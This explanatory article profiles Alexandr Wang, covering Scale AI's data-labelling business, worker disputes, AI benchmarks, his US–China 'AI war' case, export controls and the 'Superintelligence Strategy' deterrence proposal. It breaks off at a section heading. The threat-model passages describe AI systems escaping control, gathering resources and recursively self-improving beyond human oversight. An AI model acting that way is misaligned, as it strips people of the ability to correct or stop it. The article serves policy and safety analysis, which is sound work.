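# Alexandr Wang on the US–China AI race and superintelligence strategy

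## Who is Alexandr Wang, and what work shaped his views?

Alexandr Wang (born 1997) is an American entrepreneur who co-founded Scale AI, a company that supplies human-made data for training AI models. Since 2025 he has been chief AI officer of Meta, the owner of Facebook, where he leads the Meta Superintelligence Labs division. Outside the industry, people know him mostly for his views on AI and national power. He told the US government that it must win an "AI war" with China, then co-wrote a strategy paper that warns every state against trying to dominate AI. In November 2026 he wrote that humans may not keep control of the systems companies like his are building.

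Superintelligence means AI vastly better than humans at nearly all cognitive tasks. A frontier model is one of the most capable general AI models at a given time. Training and running such a model takes compute, or processing power, which in practice means very large numbers of specialised chips. Some developers keep their models on their own servers and sell access, while others release open-weight models, whose parameters (the numbers set during training) anyone can download, run and modify. Wang made his fortune in data labelling, the human work of producing, annotating or grading the examples from which AI models learn.

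### From Los Alamos to Meta

Wang grew up in Los Alamos, New Mexico, where his parents worked as physicists at the national laboratory that built the first atomic bomb. He wrote software for the question-and-answer site Quora as a teenager and briefly attended the Massachusetts Institute of Technology. In 2016 he dropped out to start Scale with Lucy Guo, a Quora colleague who left the company in 2018 and whom Paoli (2025) calls his estranged business partner. By 2021 investors valued Scale at $7.3 billion, and Wang, who owned about 15% of it, was a billionaire at 24. In June 2024 he announced that Scale would hire for "merit, excellence, and intelligence", a slogan aimed at corporate diversity programmes. Elon Musk praised the slogan, while diversity researchers said it misdescribed how those programmes work.

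Wang's move to Meta began in April 2025, when Mark Zuckerberg texted him to ask for a call after Meta's Llama 4 models had met a lukewarm reception. The call lasted about 44 minutes by Zuckerberg's recollection, according to Witman's *A 44-minute call and a memo* (2026). Two days later Wang sent a long memo saying that in Zuckerberg's place he would rely on a small number of very good researchers and be willing to start again from scratch. In June Meta paid $14.3 billion for 49% of Scale and hired Wang, its chief executive, according to O'Brien's *Meta ramps up AI efforts by paying $14.3 billion* (2025). The shares carry no votes, and the price valued Scale at more than $29 billion, according to Axios' *Meta finalizes $15 billion deal for Scale AI stake* (2025). Scale remained a separate company, and Wang stayed on its board.

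### How Scale turned human work into training data

Scale's first big market was self-driving cars. A car's software has to learn which part of a camera image is a cyclist and which is a road sign. Scale's workers drew boxes around such objects, frame by frame, and marked up the three-dimensional maps of points that laser sensors produce. In 2017 the company set up Remotasks, a platform for giving out this work in small pieces, much of it to people in Southeast Asia and Africa.

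Language models needed a different kind of human work, because a model trained only on web text is good at continuing text but unreliable at doing what a user asks. Workers write good answers for the model to imitate and compare answers that the model has written.

Suppose the prompt is a question about whether it is safe to take ibuprofen with a blood thinner. The model writes two answers. Answer A says yes, while answer B explains that the combination raises the risk of bleeding and advises asking a pharmacist. A contractor ranks B above A. That ranking is used to train a second model, the reward model, which scores answers to predict which ones people will prefer. The predicted chance that a person picks B is usually calculated as 1 / (1 + e^(−(score of B − score of A))). If the reward model initially scores A at 1.0 and B at 0.5, the predicted chance of the contractor's choice is only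 38%. Training adjusts the reward model's parameters to raise B's score relative to A's. At scores of 1.5 for B and 0 for A, the predicted chance is 82%. After many thousands of such comparisons, the reward model can score answers that no human has seen. The language model is then trained to write answers that score well, and the whole process is called reinforcement learning from human feedback.

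As models improved, an ordinary contractor could no longer tell which of two physics solutions was right, so Scale's newer platform, Outlier, recruits people with specialist knowledge. *Scale AI faces 5 GDPR complaints over tracking of Outlier AI trainers* (Rijo, 2026) describes them as independent contractors, paid by the task, who write prompts, rank answers or correct model output in fields such as coding, physics and mathematics. The privacy group noyb says there are more than 900,000 of them.

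### Does data limit progress?

Wang's work at Scale led him to claim that AI progress depends on compute, algorithms and data, and that a shortage of data will hold back the other two. When Scale raised $1 billion in May 2024, he argued that the industry would have to produce new data, including expert reasoning and records of multi-step work, because easily available web text would not improve models much further.

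Good evidence supported part of this. In 2022 OpenAI researchers trained a model called InstructGPT with the help of about 40 contractors hired through Scale and the freelance site Upwork. Human graders preferred the answers of a version with 1.3 billion parameters to those of the original GPT-3, which had 175 billion, so a modest amount of the right human data had improved usefulness more than a hundredfold increase in size. In 2024 the research group Epoch AI estimated that developers would use up the stock of public human-written text between 2026 and 2032.

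The argument against the claim is that the data need not come from people. In 2022, Anthropic showed that a model could replace human rankings for harmlessness by comparing answers against a list of written principles. In January 2025, the Chinese AI laboratory DeepSeek published stronger evidence against the claim. It had trained a model, R1-Zero, by reinforcement learning on problems whose answers a program could check, with no human-written solutions to imitate. The model's score on a hard American mathematics competition rose from 15.6% to 71.0%.

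R1-Zero narrows Wang's claim considerably but does not fully refute it. Where a program can check the answer, as in mathematics and much of coding, a model can generate its own practice material, and compute matters more than contractors. But R1-Zero's underlying model was trained on an enormous amount of human text, and DeepSeek added worked examples and a stage of preference training for the version it released as R1, partly because R1-Zero's reasoning was hard to read. Human judgement also remains scarce in work that a program can't check, such as legal advice or judging the quality of an essay. Data is still an input to progress, but it is much less clear that the kind Scale sold is the bottleneck.

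### Pay and conditions

The people who did this work have complained about it for years. In August 2023 the Washington Post reported from the Philippines that pay for some Remotasks jobs had fallen below one cent, that payments were often late, and that some workers received only a few percent of what the platform had promised. A year earlier the Oxford Internet Institute found that Remotasks met one of its ten minimum standards for fair work. Scale told the Post that it was continually improving its pay system and that payment delays were very rare.

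The main American case began in December 2024, when Steve McKinney, a former Outlier worker, sued Scale in San Francisco and named Wang personally as a defendant. His complaint alleged that recruiters promised $25 to $40 an hour and that software then cut or refused payment when a task ran over its time limit, according to Virginia Lawyers Weekly's *AI company sued for wage theft, misclassification* (2025). Bloomberg Law's *AI Trainers Get Little Time to Create Safety Data, Suit Says* (2024) reports that he also alleged workers had too little time to write safeguards, such as model responses to questions about self-harm and violence.

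The legal question was whether these workers were really independent contractors. California law presumes that a worker is an employee, with rights to a minimum wage, overtime and breaks, unless the company proves three things: that it does not control the work, that the work lies outside its usual business, and that the worker runs an independent trade of the same kind. The second is hard to prove for a data-labelling company whose contractors label data. *Scale AI Pays $12.5 Million Over Claims It Built Its AI Pipeline*, by King & Siegel, a law firm that represents workers, reports that Scale disputed the claims and then agreed to pay $12.5 million without admitting liability. The fund covers contributors who lived in California between December 2020 and February 2026. The court has given preliminary approval, which comes before a final ruling on whether the terms are fair. King & Siegel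 reads the payment as a sign of how hard the California test is for such companies to pass. That may be right, but the settlement did not decide whether the workers were employees.

Other cases have gone different ways:

- The US Department of Labor investigated Scale over possible labour violations and dropped the inquiry in May 2025. On the same day another worker sued, alleging among other things that she had no meal or rest breaks, Gazetteer SF reported.
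- In January 2025 a group of contractors sued over psychological harm, saying that Scale had them work through violent and disturbing material without mental health support. The case, *Schuster v. Scale AI*, was still before a federal court in California when Workforce Bulletin discussed it.
- In October 2026 noyb filed five complaints with regulators in France, Italy, the Netherlands and Austria. They allege that Outlier tracked workers with advertising and analytics tools, put them through repeated identity checks, and ignored requests for their own data. Scale called the allegations "unfounded and inaccurate" and said that it discloses its practices and obtains consent, according to EconoTimes' *noyb Files Five EU Privacy Complaints Over Scale AI's Outlier Platform* (2026). No regulator had ruled when the complaints became public.

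Some of this is common in the industry. AlgorithmWatch's *The AI Revolution Comes With the Exploitation of Gig Workers* draws on more than 50 interviews with contractors for Outlier and its competitors, and describes the same reduced pay for overtime that McKinney alleged. Interviews like these show that a practice exists, but they can't establish how many of Outlier's workers it affects, and no court has made a finding on that.

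### Testing models

Scale also built a business evaluating AI models, which led Wang to work with people mainly concerned about catastrophic risk. In August 2023 Scale supplied the platform for a public red-teaming event at the hacking convention DEF CON, where some 2,200 people tried to make several companies' chatbots misbehave. Later that year Scale founded its Safety, Evaluations and Alignment Lab (SEAL), which began publishing leaderboards of AI models in May 2024. SEAL kept its test questions private so that developers could not train on them. Another source of bias remained, because Scale was ranking its own customers' products.

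In February 2024 the Pentagon gave Scale a one-year contract to test and evaluate language models for military use. That August, the US AI Safety Institute, part of the Commerce Department, signed a research and testing agreement with Scale. In February 2025 the institute made Scale an outside evaluator of models.

The most important collaboration for Wang's later views was with the Center for AI Safety, a nonprofit directed by the researcher Dan Hendrycks. In March 2024 the center, Wang's company Scale AI and a group of academics released the Weapons of Mass Destruction Proxy, or WMDP. Its 3,668 multiple-choice questions on biology, chemistry and cybersecurity serve as a proxy for knowledge that would help someone build a weapon, without revealing that knowledge. WMDP was also designed to test whether developers could remove such knowledge from a model. The researchers' removal method lowered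 one small open-weight model's score on the biology questions from about 64% to about 31%, where guessing yields 25%. GPT-4 scored about 82% on those questions in 2024, and xAI reported about 87% for Grok 4 in 2025. Because scores are already so high, WMDP is now more useful for checking safeguards than for tracking progress.

Humanity's Last Exam, released in January 2025, had the opposite aim. It was meant to be a test of academic knowledge so hard that models would take a long time to master it. Nearly 1,000 contributors, mostly academics, wrote the questions, and the final version has 2,500 of them across more than a hundred subjects. At launch GPT-4o scored about 3% and OpenAI's o1 about 9%. These scores were low partly because the organisers had thrown out questions that the leading models could answer. By November 2025 Google reported 37.5% for Gemini 3 Pro without tools, and the models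 of late 2026 are much stronger. In 2025 FutureHouse, a nonprofit that builds AI for science, estimated that published research contradicts the official answers to about 29% of the chemistry and biology questions, so a perfect score may not be desirable.

Hendrycks became an adviser to Scale in November 2024, on a one-dollar salary. He and Wang published a strategy paper with Eric Schmidt, the former head of Google, in March 2025, a year after WMDP and about six weeks after Humanity's Last Exam. Wang was therefore working with people worried about catastrophic AI risk well before he put his name to their arguments, and also while he was calling for victory in an AI war.

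### What Wang stood to gain

Scale sold data to AI laboratories, and software and testing to government agencies, including the military. While he ran the company and owned a large part of it, Wang urged more federal spending on AI, faster military adoption and a national effort to produce data, all of which would have brought Scale business. Rijo reports that in May 2026, after Wang had left as chief executive, Scale announced that the Pentagon had raised the ceiling of one agreement from $100 million to $500 million. The ceiling is the most the Pentagon may spend, not the amount it has paid.

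The deal gave Meta nearly half of Scale, which also supplied Meta's rivals. The prompts and rankings that a laboratory orders from Scale reveal what it is working on. In June 2025 Reuters reported that Google, then Scale's largest customer, planned to cut ties. OpenAI told Bloomberg that it had begun winding down its work with Scale before the deal. In July Scale cut 200 jobs, about 14% of its staff. The break may not have been complete, since noyb still named Google and OpenAI among Scale's customers in October 2026. Meta said it would "deepen the work we do together producing data for AI models", in a statement quoted in RTÉ's *Meta poaches 28-year-old Scale AI CEO after taking multibillion dollar stake*.

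Wang sells data to the Pentagon, which is a reason to check his claims about China and superintelligence against evidence that doesn't come from him or from Scale. His business interest doesn't refute those claims, since he can still be right that the Pentagon needs more data, and he may know the subject better than his critics do.

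## Why does Wang say the United States must win an AI race with China?

Since 2022 Wang has argued that the United States is in an AI war with China and could lose it. He first made the case in an essay, *The AI War and How to Win It*. In 2023 he repeated it in a TED talk and before a House Armed Services subcommittee, and in 2025 he took it to President Trump and the House Energy and Commerce Committee. The wording varies, but the argument has three premises:

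1. AI will decide who wins wars, and economic leadership will follow. The essay predicts that AI will devise and carry out combat strategy, and that swarms of autonomous drones will turn aircraft carriers into easy targets.
2. China is spending more on military AI, adopting it faster, and leading in some of the techniques that matter most on a battlefield.
3. An AI lead lasts. The essay says the winner of this decade will dominate for the next 50 years, so a Chinese win would leave democracies exposed to an authoritarian power.

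Wang concludes that the United States must move first and build an "overwhelming advantage". In the essay, he calls on the Pentagon to shift 25% of its budget to AI-enabled capabilities by 2032. A quarter of the 2020 budget would have been about $173 billion, nearly as much as China's whole official defence budget.

To support the first premise, Wang cited the war in Ukraine and CICERO, a program that played the negotiation game Diplomacy at a human level. Ukraine is much stronger evidence, because cheap drones changed that war, while Diplomacy is a board game with fixed rules in which every player can see all the pieces.

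The evidence for the third premise is thin. In a May 2025 interview, CSIS's *Scale AI’s Alexandr Wang on Securing U.S. AI Leadership* (2025), Wang said that AI systems which improve quickly compound their advantage, so there "might be" a winner-take-all dynamic. That is a good deal weaker than 50 years of dominance. (CSIS, the Center for Strategic and International Studies, is a Washington think tank.)

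Most of the essay's facts concern the second premise. In 2022 Chinese teams held the top five places on a standard image-recognition leaderboard, and a Chinese language model had outperformed GPT-3, so Wang put China at most a year behind in language models. In his January 2025 letter to Trump, he wrote that Chinese models were more than a year behind in 2023. Either the gap grew after he wrote the essay or he had understated it. Wang also warned in the essay that China might invade Taiwan within five years, perhaps as early as 2023, which left little time to prepare.

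### Does China's military spend more on AI?

Wang's best-known figure is that China spends ten times as large a share of its military budget on AI as the United States does. According to the essay, the People's Liberation Army (PLA) spent $1.6 billion to $2.7 billion on AI in 2020 out of a $178 billion budget, while the Pentagon spent $800 million to $1.3 billion out of $693 billion.

Those dollar ranges come from *Harnessed Lightning*, a study by Fedasiuk, Melot and Murphy (2021) for Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET). They examined 18,354 public Chinese military equipment contracts from 2020 and found that 343 (1.9%) involved AI or autonomy. If AI's share of spending matches its share of contracts, it accounts for about $1.6 billion of the roughly $86 billion the PLA spends on equipment each year. They treat this figure as a minimum because the largest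 AI projects are probably secret. The $2.7 billion comes from an earlier CSET estimate of the most China could have spent on defence AI research in 2018, with the caveat "and possibly much less".

The American range leaves out $1.7 billion to $3.5 billion for unmanned and autonomous systems, although 35% of the Chinese contracts were for intelligent or autonomous vehicles. Adding that money brings American spending to $2.5 billion to $4.8 billion, which is more than China spent. At the midpoints, China's share of its budget is then a little over twice the American share, down from about eight times. Including all of the money may overstate American spending on AI, since some of the drones probably had little AI in them.

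Fedasiuk and colleagues concluded that the two militaries' AI spending was "likely on par", but Wang used their numbers to say that China was outspending the United States in absolute terms.

The claim also changed as he repeated it. At the July 2023 hearing, he put the budget shares at one to two percent for China and 0.1 to 0.2 percent for the United States (Defense One, 2023), and TIME reported him saying that China spent three times more on developing AI tools. In a January 2025 letter to Trump, he wrote that China's government outspends America's "by about 10 times on AI implementation and adoption". This compares total spending rather than budget shares, and the letter gives no source for it.

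All of this is now out of date, and it is hard to argue in 2026 that the Pentagon is neglecting AI. IBM's *Federal AI Spending in 2026* (2026) puts the potential value of the Defense Department's AI contracts at $90.7 billion. The Pentagon has asked to raise the budget of its autonomous warfare group from $225 million to $55 billion in fiscal 2027, according to The Cipher Brief's *AI, Autonomous Weapons, and the Pentagon’s $55 Billion Bet on Future War*. However, contract ceilings and budget requests aren't money spent, and there is no comparable Chinese figure.

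Wang's claim about speed has better support. According to a summary by the news site Hvylya, CSET researchers reviewed thousands of PLA procurement documents and found that the PLA was running quick, cheap experiments in every domain of warfare, at a pace the Pentagon's purchasing system can't match.

### What did Wang ask the government to do?

On January 21, 2025, the day after Trump's inauguration, Wang took out a full-page advertisement in the Washington Post. It read "Dear President Trump, America must win the AI war", as Albergotti (2025), in *Scale AI CEO to Trump*, reported. The accompanying letter, which Scale AI published, asked for five things:

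- **Spending.** The government should exceed China's funding for putting AI to use, and divide the money more as industry does: about 60% on compute, 30% on data and 10% on algorithms. Wang said that it was spending roughly 90% on algorithms.
- **Workforce.** A task force should review regulations that might hold back AI jobs.
- **Government adoption.** Every federal agency should be fully "AI-ready" by 2027, which mainly means putting its data into a form that AI systems can use.
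- **Energy.** A plan within 100 days should aim for the cheapest electricity in the world.
- **Safety.** Regulators should govern AI by sector and use and look for gaps in existing rules, while the National Institute of Standards and Technology develops tests for frontier models.

Wang (2025) testified to the Energy and Commerce Committee on April 9, 2025, that China led on data, the United States led on compute, and the two were tied on algorithms. He proposed a National AI Data Reserve, a shared store of government data for AI programs. He also wanted Congress to require every agency to start, within a year, at least one large program using AI agents, which are systems that carry out tasks on their own. He said agencies had listed more than 1,700 possible uses, but none had made meaningful progress.

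Scale sold this kind of work, but there was an adoption gap. In March 2026, Mahmood (2026), in *Building AI Readiness in the U.S. Government*, still found the federal government not fully prepared and blamed slow hiring and dysfunctional procurement, problems that more data would not fix.

### How many chips did DeepSeek have?

Two days after the advertisement, at the World Economic Forum in Davos, Wang said DeepSeek's new models were roughly on par with the best American ones, according to Newsio (2025). He then told CNBC that his "understanding" was that the company had about 50,000 H100s, which it couldn't discuss because of American export controls. The H100 was then one of the leading AI chips from the American designer Nvidia, and the US government had banned its sale to China.

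DeepSeek's own report on its V3 model gave a very different number, 2,048 H800s. Nvidia designed the H800, a version of the H100 with slower connections between chips, to comply with the 2022 controls. The US government banned the H800 too in October 2023.

Both figures could be true, because Wang was talking about the chips a company owns and DeepSeek about the chips it used for one training run. That run took 2.788 million chip-hours, or about 57 days on 2,048 chips. A company with 50,000 chips could have done the same run on about 4% of them and used the rest for experiments, other models and serving customers. The V3 report therefore can't confirm or refute Wang's figure, since a company with only 2,048 chips could also have produced the model.

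Later estimates suggest that Wang was partly right. Fortune (2025) reported that DeepSeek had acknowledged having 10,000 older A100s, bought before the controls. According to CSET, Dylan Patel of the chip research firm SemiAnalysis estimated that DeepSeek had at least 20,000 Hopper-generation chips, half H100s and half H800s. SemiAnalysis put the total nearer 50,000 when it included H20s, weaker Hopper chips that were then legal to sell in China. Wang may have heard that total and assumed that all the chips were H100s.

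American officials have since made several findings and allegations:

- In April 2025 a House committee concluded that DeepSeek had obtained restricted Nvidia chips through shell companies and third-party vendors, according to House Select Committee on China's *The Select* (2025).
- A State Department official told Reuters that DeepSeek had tried to get H100s through shell companies in Southeast Asia, as Asia Times reported.
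- In February 2026 a senior official said that DeepSeek had trained its next model on Blackwells, the generation after Hopper, but would not say how the government knew, according to Reuters' *China's DeepSeek trained AI model on Nvidia's best chip despite US ban* (2026).

Nvidia told Bloomberg that it had no evidence for an earlier report of smuggled chips in hidden data centres, according to The Decoder. Wang's broader claim, that DeepSeek had chips it was not supposed to have, looks much stronger than it did in January 2025, but nobody has publicly confirmed that the company had 50,000 H100s.

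### Do export controls help?

Wang thinks the chip controls help, though it isn't obvious that they were working if DeepSeek got close to the frontier with smuggled or weakened chips. At Davos he said that Chinese laboratories would be "limited by the chip controls" from then on, Zafar reported in *Chinese AI Lab DeepSeek Has 50,000 NVIDIA H100 AI GPUs*. In April he told Congress that the controls had helped preserve the American lead in compute "for the time being", while Huawei and the chipmaker SMIC were catching up.

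He supports controls more cautiously than his talk of war suggests. He didn't ask for tighter ones in his letter to Trump or his testimony, although *Superintelligence Strategy*, the paper he had just published with Hendrycks and Schmidt, proposes tracking advanced chips. In May 2025 he called the subject "complicated". He said a new Huawei system offered about twice the computing power of Nvidia's leading one but used about five times the electricity, which is a good tradeoff for a country that can build power stations as fast as China does.

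Critics say the controls speed up the growth of China's own chip industry. A Chinese company that can't buy from Nvidia has to buy from Huawei, which then has the customers and revenue to improve. Nvidia has called the controls "misguided", and David Sacks, then Trump's AI adviser, argued that Chinese AI should run on American chips, according to Transformer's *How Silicon Valley sold Washington an AI race*. CSIS's *DeepSeek, Huawei, Export Controls, and the Future of the U.S.-China AI Race* reports that Huawei's founder, Ren Zhengfei, has said the controls now hurt less and that he is leading more than 2,000 companies towards over 70% self-sufficiency in semiconductors by 2028.

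Evidence from 2026 partly supports each side. In November, Epoch AI estimated that Huawei's site at Horinger in Inner Mongolia, one of China's largest AI data centres, has about 7% of the computing capacity of the largest American one. China has plenty of electricity, but Huawei makes far fewer chips than Nvidia, and its best ones are less efficient. A later report by the House Select Committee on China also finds that Chinese AI still depends on Western supply, including imported chipmaking equipment. But DeepSeek said in December that Huawei's Ascend 950 chips already handle substantial live traffic for its V4.1 Flash model, according to TechNode. Running a finished model for users is easier than training one, but it is a large part of the market.

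Beijing was already aiming for 70% self-sufficiency in chips by 2025 under an industrial plan from 2015, seven years before the main American controls. The controls probably sped up an effort that was going to happen anyway. Relaxing them may not win back Chinese customers, either. Two months after Trump allowed sales of the H200, a stronger Hopper chip, Nvidia had sold none to China, according to Bloomberg's *Nvidia Has Sold Zero H200s to China, Top US Export Enforcer Says* (2026). So far the controls seem to have done much more to limit how much compute China has than to stop it from building good models.

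### What does Scale sell to the military?

Scale's military products give some idea of what winning the "AI war" would involve in practice. The three best-known help people read, plan and decide, and none fires a weapon.

Donovan, which Scale launched in 2023, lets staff ask a language model questions about orders, intelligence reports and other documents, including classified ones. The model finds relevant passages and drafts a summary or a set of options, and the officer who asked decides what to do with the answer. The Army's XVIII Airborne Corps was an early user.

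In November 2024 Scale released Defense Llama, a version of Meta's open-weight Llama 3 that it had trained further on military doctrine and the laws of war, and offered it to US national security users through Donovan. That month The Intercept showed weapons experts an example from Scale's advertising, in which a user asks which guided bombs an F-35B could use to destroy a reinforced concrete building with little collateral damage, and the chatbot replies with a list. The experts thought the advice worthless, because the right weapon depends on details the question leaves out, such as how the building is made and what the attack is meant to achieve. Scale replied that the example was hypothetical and didn't represent what a deployed model, trained for a particular customer, would say.

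Thunderforge is the most ambitious of the three. The Defense Innovation Unit, the Pentagon's office for buying commercial technology, awarded Scale the main contract in March 2025, with the commands for the Indo-Pacific and Europe as the first users. Thunderforge's AI agents help planners draft courses of action and test them in simulated war games, and commanders choose among the results. Wang told CSIS that today's planning is too slow, and called the goal "agentic warfare".

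He also said he wanted government processes to move to having a human "on the loop". A person in the loop approves each step, while a person on the loop supervises and steps in when something looks wrong. Wang was talking about government services, not Thunderforge, but the same pressure applies to war planning. If Thunderforge is meant to produce plans faster than a staff can, the staff will have less time to check each one, even if a commander still signs it.

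### Is racing the rational choice?

One objection is that China isn't running the race that Americans describe. Transformer points out that China's AI+ Initiative, its main plan for the technology, doesn't mention superintelligence or artificial general intelligence and concentrates on spreading AI through the economy. This strongly challenges the view that the two countries are racing to build superintelligence, but it is less of a challenge to Wang's 2022 argument, which was about military adoption. He told Congress that the PLA had issued 81 contracts to language-model companies in the first half of 2024, and a country can want AI for its army without wanting superintelligence.

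A more serious objection accepts that the two countries are rivals but denies that racing is the sensible response. Martin and Kelly (2026), in *A Game-Theory Basis for US-China Cooperation on AI Governance (Part I)*, argue that mutual restraint on frontier AI is the rational choice for each state. A simple model shows what would have to be true for this to hold. Suppose that each country either races or holds back, and that the results for the United States range from 1 (worst) to 4 (best). Suppose also that if one or both race, there is a 20% chance of a disaster that takes 10 points from everyone, which lowers the expected score by 2.

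| What the two countries do | US score, no shared danger | US score, 20% chance of disaster |
|---|---|---|
| Both hold back | 3 | 3 |
| Only the US races | 4 | 2 |
| Both race | 2 | 0 |
| Only China races | 1 | −1 |

Without the shared danger, the United States does better by racing, whether China holds back (4 beats 3) or races (2 beats 1). China faces the same payoffs, so both race and end up with 2 when they could have had 3. This is the prisoner's dilemma, and it is roughly the situation Wang described in 2022. With the danger included, a country still does better by racing if the other races (0 beats −1), but it does better by holding back if the other holds back (3 beats 2). Each side should therefore hold back if it is confident that the other will.

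With these scores, the change happens once the chance of disaster exceeds 10%. Restraint would be the best choice whatever the other side does only if a two-way race were also much more dangerous than a one-way race, for example because both sides cut corners on safety.

Wang now seems to accept that the danger of losing control of AI is real. *Meta's AI Chief Says Superintelligence Is Arriving* (Faisal, 2026) quotes his essay of November 22, 2026, in which he wrote that it is "hard to imagine" humanity keeping control over fully unconstrained recursive self-improvement, meaning AI that keeps improving itself. An AI system that nobody controls would be as bad for the United States as for China.

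A supporter of Wang would reply that the two countries lack confidence in each other. Analysts could count missile silos in satellite pictures during the Cold War, but a satellite picture of a data centre doesn't show what the chips inside are being used to train. If China raced in secret while the United States held back, the United States would get the worst result in the table. Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, argues in Situational Awareness that a healthy lead would give democracies room for error around the arrival of superintelligence, and that only American leadership could bring about an agreement to limit its spread.

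The argument about verification is strong, and it makes inspection and chip tracking more valuable than another increase in spending. The argument about a lead works only if the leader is willing to use some of it to slow down. In his letter to Trump, Wang asks for tests and standards but doesn't say when, if ever, the United States should slow down.

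## What does "Superintelligence Strategy" propose, and would its deterrence work?

In *Superintelligence Strategy*, published six weeks after Wang's advertisement to Trump, Wang, Hendrycks and Schmidt argue that no state can safely try to reach superintelligence alone, because its rivals would sabotage the attempt. They call this standoff Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM). The name recalls mutual assured destruction (MAD), the Cold War standoff in which each superpower knew that launching a nuclear attack would lead to its own destruction.

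### Threats and rejected strategies

"Superintelligence Strategy" starts from three threats: rival states, terrorists and loss of control. A country with a large enough lead in AI could develop new drones, cyberweapons and missile defences faster than anyone could counter them. Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang call such a lead a strategic monopoly, because rivals would be at its mercy even if they had nuclear weapons. Terrorists could use an AI with the skills of an expert virologist or hacker to attempt attacks that only states can manage today. Humans could also lose control of AI gradually, as companies and governments let it make more decisions to keep up with competitors, or suddenly, if a capable system escapes and starts gathering resources.

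Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang reject three existing strategies. Under the hands-off strategy, the government would put no requirements on AI companies, not even tests for weapons capabilities, and would let them sell chips and release models to anyone, including adversaries. A voluntary moratorium would halt development now or once models showed dangerous abilities, but no state could be sure that the others had stopped. The monopoly strategy is a "Manhattan Project" to reach superintelligence first. A congressional commission on China recommended something like it in 2024 (Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum, 2025, *Against racing to AGI*). Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang object that nobody could hide a project of that size, and that China would respond to it as a threat to its survival.

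"Superintelligence Strategy" proposes deterrence, nonproliferation and competitiveness instead. Nonproliferation means keeping the most dangerous AI away from terrorists and rogue states. Governments would track advanced chips. *The Nuclear-Level Risk of Superintelligent AI*, a TIME op-ed announcing the paper, compares these chips to uranium. Developers would guard their models and hold back open-weight versions that could help someone build a weapon, since nobody can recall a model after its release. Competitiveness means making more chips at home, in case a war cuts off Taiwan's, and getting drones and other AI into the armed forces. Much of this fits Wang's earlier case for military adoption and export controls. Deterrence is the unusual part, and it has drawn most of the criticism.

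### How a small lead could become a large one

MAIM is mainly meant to prevent an intelligence recursion, in which AIs design their successors without human involvement. "Superintelligence Strategy" describes a developer that builds an AI researcher working at 100 times human speed and runs 10,000 copies of it. Without other bottlenecks, the copies would do as much work in a year as a million people. The actual speedup would be far smaller because experiments still take time and compute, but even a tenfold speedup would fit a decade of progress into a year.

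Suppose the United States is six months ahead of China and starts a recursion at that tenfold pace, while China continues at the ordinary pace. A year later, the United States has made ten years of progress and China has made one, so the American lead has grown from six months to nine and a half years.

Critics doubt that this would happen. Wildeford and Delaney, in *Mutual sabotage of AI probably won't work*, point out that progress had been fairly steady up to 2025, with China about six months behind. China could also steal the leading models, and it could protect enough of its nuclear weapons to keep deterring an attack. Hendrycks and Khoja replied to critics in *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option* (2025), which Wang did not sign. They argue that most frontier companies are planning for a recursion, and that governments can't base their security on the hope that those companies are wrong.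 This is a good reason for governments to prepare, but it isn't evidence that a recursion would produce a strategic monopoly. There may be no monopoly if China can keep up or steal the models.

### How MAIM would work

If Chinese intelligence learned that an American laboratory was about to hand all of its research over to AIs, Chinese leaders would have a reason to stop the project whether or not they expected the Americans to keep control of the result. The Americans might gain a strategic monopoly if they kept control, and the AI would threaten China along with everyone else if they lost it. An American promise to use superintelligence peacefully wouldn't change that.

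They would also have the means, because training a frontier model takes billions of dollars' worth of hardware, in datacenters so large and hot that developers can't easily put them underground. Hendrycks and Khoja add that security at most laboratories is lax and that a powerful state could block the supply of the best chips for months or years.

The response would follow what strategists call an escalation ladder, moving from espionage to covert sabotage, open cyberattacks, physical strikes on datacenters, and finally attacks on targets unrelated to AI. Each step gives the other side a chance to back down. MAIM is supposed to deter governments from starting a recursion at all, because they would expect this response.

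Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang expect some version of this standoff to arise by default, but they think states must work to keep it stable. They want states to tell each other what they would do and when, so that nobody mistakes a limited attack for the start of a war. They also want datacenters built in remote places, where an attack would kill few people. Inspections, eventually with AI's help, should let states tell a dangerous project from a datacenter that runs consumer chatbots. With enough transparency, states could eventually run a recursion slowly and under joint supervision, so the strategy doesn't aim to ban superintelligence permanently. Axios reported that in September 2026 the United States announced an AI dialogue with China and a channel for AI incidents, which supplies some of the communication MAIM needs but falls far short of inspections.

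"Superintelligence Strategy" is less clear about how much American vulnerability it accepts. The TIME op-ed describes MAIM as "designed to maintain strategic advantage" and calls for the United States to expand its cyberattack capabilities and its surveillance of rivals. It acknowledges that Xi Jinping or Vladimir Putin might threaten American projects in the same way. But MAIM is stable only if American projects stay as exposed as Chinese ones, and it is much harder to persuade Washington to accept that.

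### Would rivals know when to act?

A threat works best when the other side knows what would trigger it. David Abecassis of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit that favours halting frontier development, argues in MIRI's *Refining MAIM* (2025) that the strategy has no workable red line. If AIs write most of a laboratory's code one year, run most of its experiments the next, and choose the experiments the year after, no single step looks like a good reason to attack. Waiting until people have stopped doing the research altogether gives a clearer line but may leave very little time to act. Abecassis also finds the plan circular, because states are supposed to win inspections by threatening sabotage but may need inspections to know when to carry out the threat.

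Hendrycks and Khoja answer that a huge fleet of AIs designing the next generation on its own is a clear enough line. They say most projections put superintelligence months to years after that point, which leaves time to act. They also argue that a vague line can deter. American generals have indicated that a sufficiently destructive cyberattack could bring a nuclear response, without specifying how destructive, and no rival has taken down the American power grid.

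The power grid is a weak comparison because everyone notices a blackout, while a recursion would be harder to detect because it would happen on a company's own servers. Abecassis would draw the line much earlier, at making advanced chips or at gathering enough of them in one place to train a frontier model. A foreign government could check that far more easily, but the earlier line would also delay the benefits of advanced AI.

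Even with an agreed line, governments could misread what they see. In AI Frontiers' *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* (2025), Jason Ross Arnold imagines China stockpiling chips for a national cloud service. If Washington takes this for a bid for superintelligence, it may sabotage a harmless project and provoke retaliation. Governments could also miss a real threat, because a laboratory could make a breakthrough in algorithms that doesn't show up in its chip purchases or datacenter size. DeepSeek's R1 surprised senior officials from both the Biden and Trump administrations. Arnold adds that the spying MAIM requires would look a lot like stealing secrets to get ahead.

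Hendrycks and Khoja reply that poor visibility would make any race to superintelligence dangerous, with or without MAIM, and that their transparency measures would help. They are right that MAIM didn't create this problem, but MAIM depends on solving it more than most strategies do, because a government has to trust its intelligence enough to attack a nuclear power.

### Would sabotage stop a project?

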